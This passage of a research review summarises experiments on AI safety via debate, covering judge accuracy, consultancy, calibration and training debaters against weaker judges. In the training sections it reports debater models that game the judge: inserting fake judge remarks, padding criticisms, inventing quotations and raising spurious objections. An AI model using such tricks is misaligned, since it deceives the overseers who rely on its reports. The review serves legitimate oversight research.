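These debaters came closer to optimal play than those in most later experiments. They had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before every move. But the game had no language, so neither side could make false statements during play or build an obfuscated argument. The experiment shows that a few fragments chosen by opponents can be much better evidence than the same number chosen at random.

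### When the judge lacks information

The next experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published two papers in 2022 in which people debated the answers before human judges. Each debater had one turn in the first paper and two in the second. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues say the judges in these experiments could see the passage, but Carro and colleagues note that the judges' access to information was incomplete.

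*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) let the judge see only the passages of a story that the debaters quoted. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate was effective with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could again read a story that the weaker judge couldn't. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their accuracy improved when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

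Part of debate's lead over consultancy may have come from a gullible judge. Michael, first author of the 2023 study, said in his talk that the AI judge in the earlier comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), therefore trained a calibrated judge, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. The researchers also trained a Llama model to debate against itself. The judge still saw the story only through the debaters' quotations. Michael reported that debate was the only method they tested in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate.

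In all these hidden-story experiments, the judge could have understood the story but didn't have the text. If the question is why a character left town, and one sentence in the story gives the reason, the honest debater can quote that sentence, and the judge needs no special skill to understand it. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

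### When the judge lacks skill

Most of the work that debate is meant to supervise is hard even when nothing is hidden from the judge, who may have every line of a proof and still not see that one of them is wrong. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier study also led by Kenton, tested this by having weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and tasks that combine text and images. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the experiments with hidden stories. Carro and colleagues add that debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question without a debate, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

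Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions in which debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it chose whether to agree or criticise. A weaker model saw the task, the solution and the whole debate, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

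The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. The gain in the last column is the debate score minus the consultancy score, with both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
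| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions for the judge, but it remained significant.

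A larger gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge didn't guarantee that debate would help. Qwen3-4B trailed its debater by 13 percentage points and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-35B trailed by about 9 and gained a lot. Debate helped when the critic recognised wrong solutions better than a judge who saw only the solution, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in nearly all the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With gpt-oss, the judge did this in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

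Both conditions failed in each of the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

When debate did help, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic could give them a specific claim to test, such as that the program fails on a particular input. Such a claim resembles a good final statement, because a judge can check it by tracing that input through the program, without checking every other input. But these judges also read the rest of the debate.

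### People with mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start with the wrong idea. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as research on mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of competing statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in a pair, each with three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no secret documents, but they had more knowledge than the judges, who were non-experts. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading a complete debate.

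Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In consultancy, where a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The consultancy group also started closer to 50% and so had fewer mistakes to correct.

In another version, judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a related question. For example, a judge who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly above chance, so the result is only weak evidence that a correction carries over to other questions.

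*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports a harsher test, based on detective stories. Two AI debaters knew the whole story and accused different suspects. The 369 judges had not read the story but saw all six turns of a debate. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later turns to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They made the arguments longer, filled them with professional jargon, added logical fallacies, or relied on the judge's attachment to early information. The control was the original debate.

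The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a significant effect when analysed separately. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

Speaking order made a larger difference. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But in the digit game, going second was an advantage. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier evidence suggested that judges favour the second speaker. The better position seems to vary between experiments, so a fixed order could give one debater an advantage unrelated to truth.

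Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been better judges to begin with, so instructions to focus on physical evidence might not help everyone.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied subjective questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to refer to. It assigned the judge a character, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. Experiments like this can measure which arguments win, but they can't measure the judge's accuracy.

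### How much a judge's confidence is worth

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used the Brier score to measure how well human judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A judge who is 80% sure that a statement is true scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

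| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Before the debates, the judges' probabilities were slightly less useful than answering 50% every time, and afterwards they were slightly more useful. Consultancy made judges' probabilities much worse, and its judges were significantly overconfident when they felt sure. Debate's advantage in accuracy over consultancy was about 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream prior beliefs, more than three times as large as for judges with skeptical ones.

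Carro and colleagues combined their debate and deliberation data to see what would happen if developers kept only the more confident judgements. After the debate, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and excluded nearly three quarters of all judgements.

In Carro and colleagues' data, judges who were less sure before the debate improved by about four points more than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

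### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several AI models. They asked each model for its answer before and after:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

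Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct few mistakes but could mislead them on many questions. The people in the experiment knew few of the answers beforehand, so debate had more mistakes to correct and fewer chances to mislead them.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false belief about the general topic. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct statement 3.5% of the time before the debate and 20.2% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that keeps the false belief may just be following the instruction, so these results are hard to compare with a person's honest mistake.

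Letting judges discuss the case could make their decisions worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, these figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who were right reported higher confidence than those who were wrong, but changed their answer at least as often. Discussion did improve accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models.

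### Training debaters against a weaker judge

In the experiments with people, and in most of those with models, the debaters were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training tests the judge much harder, because a model can try thousands of arguments and repeat whatever earns a reward.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In debate, the judge saw the problem, Alice's solution and Bob's criticism, but not their private reasoning. In the comparison condition, it saw only the problem and Alice's solution. The debaters had no extra information, and Alice was slightly less capable than the judge at first but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress, but not for training in either condition.

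Without a critic, Alice learned to add fake remarks from the judge or Bob to her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

When Bob took part, these tricks didn't become dominant, and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained her directly on the correct answers. Debate thus closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.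 They also note that their statistics overstate how certain the difference in peaks is, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The result depended on limiting Bob's criticism to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms until he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe the longer text. The authors think that current models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. They also describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

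Breaking solutions into smaller steps didn't protect the judge when there was no opponent. Kenton and colleagues asked Alice to write her solution as short numbered steps, hoping the judge could check each one easily. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect the format distracted her from the mathematics.

They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. However, a prompt is easy to override, and they left it to later work to test models that have learned to deceive.

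### Whether longer debates help

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening speech. In the pairs where debate helped, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged.

Kenton and colleagues found that a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob, didn't help their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The extra turn did help this weaker judge, and Alice became almost as accurate as she was in two-turn debates with the usual judge. In the debates, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she replied in capital letters.

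Instead of training the debaters, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a method that takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model acted as the judge, reading the complete exchanges and estimating the chance that each solution was right. The researchers then calculated how accurate the solutions would be if the debaters increasingly favoured arguments that did well with this judge.

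On programming problems, when there was no critic, stronger selection made the judge more convinced but the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and a reply from the first debater improved accuracy further. The reply also helped with visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs in Lean, where giving the first debater more room to think worked better than debate. Selecting stronger criticisms made no clear difference on any task. The main results covered only 28 questions, and the method can't reveal tricks that a model would learn over many rounds of training.

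The critic had no private reasoning, so it had to look for errors in public and often raised several mistaken objections before it found a real error. Arcadia Alignment reports that by then the judge was very suspicious of the critic, even when the last objection was correct. A judge who saw only that objection would not have had this reason to distrust the critic.

### Finding the flaw and convincing the judge

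Kenton and colleagues also tested Bob's ability to recognise a wrong answer separately from his ability to persuade. They kept Alice's model fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to assess her answers reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether they were right, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its first opinion too rarely.

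Their rules also made judging harder than it is in the theory. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final number was correct, regardless of her reasoning. Even if Bob showed that one of her steps was wrong, she might have reached the right number by luck or by another route, so the judge might have to solve the problem independently. In Ideal Debate, Alice would lose once Bob led the debate to the false step and she could not justify it.
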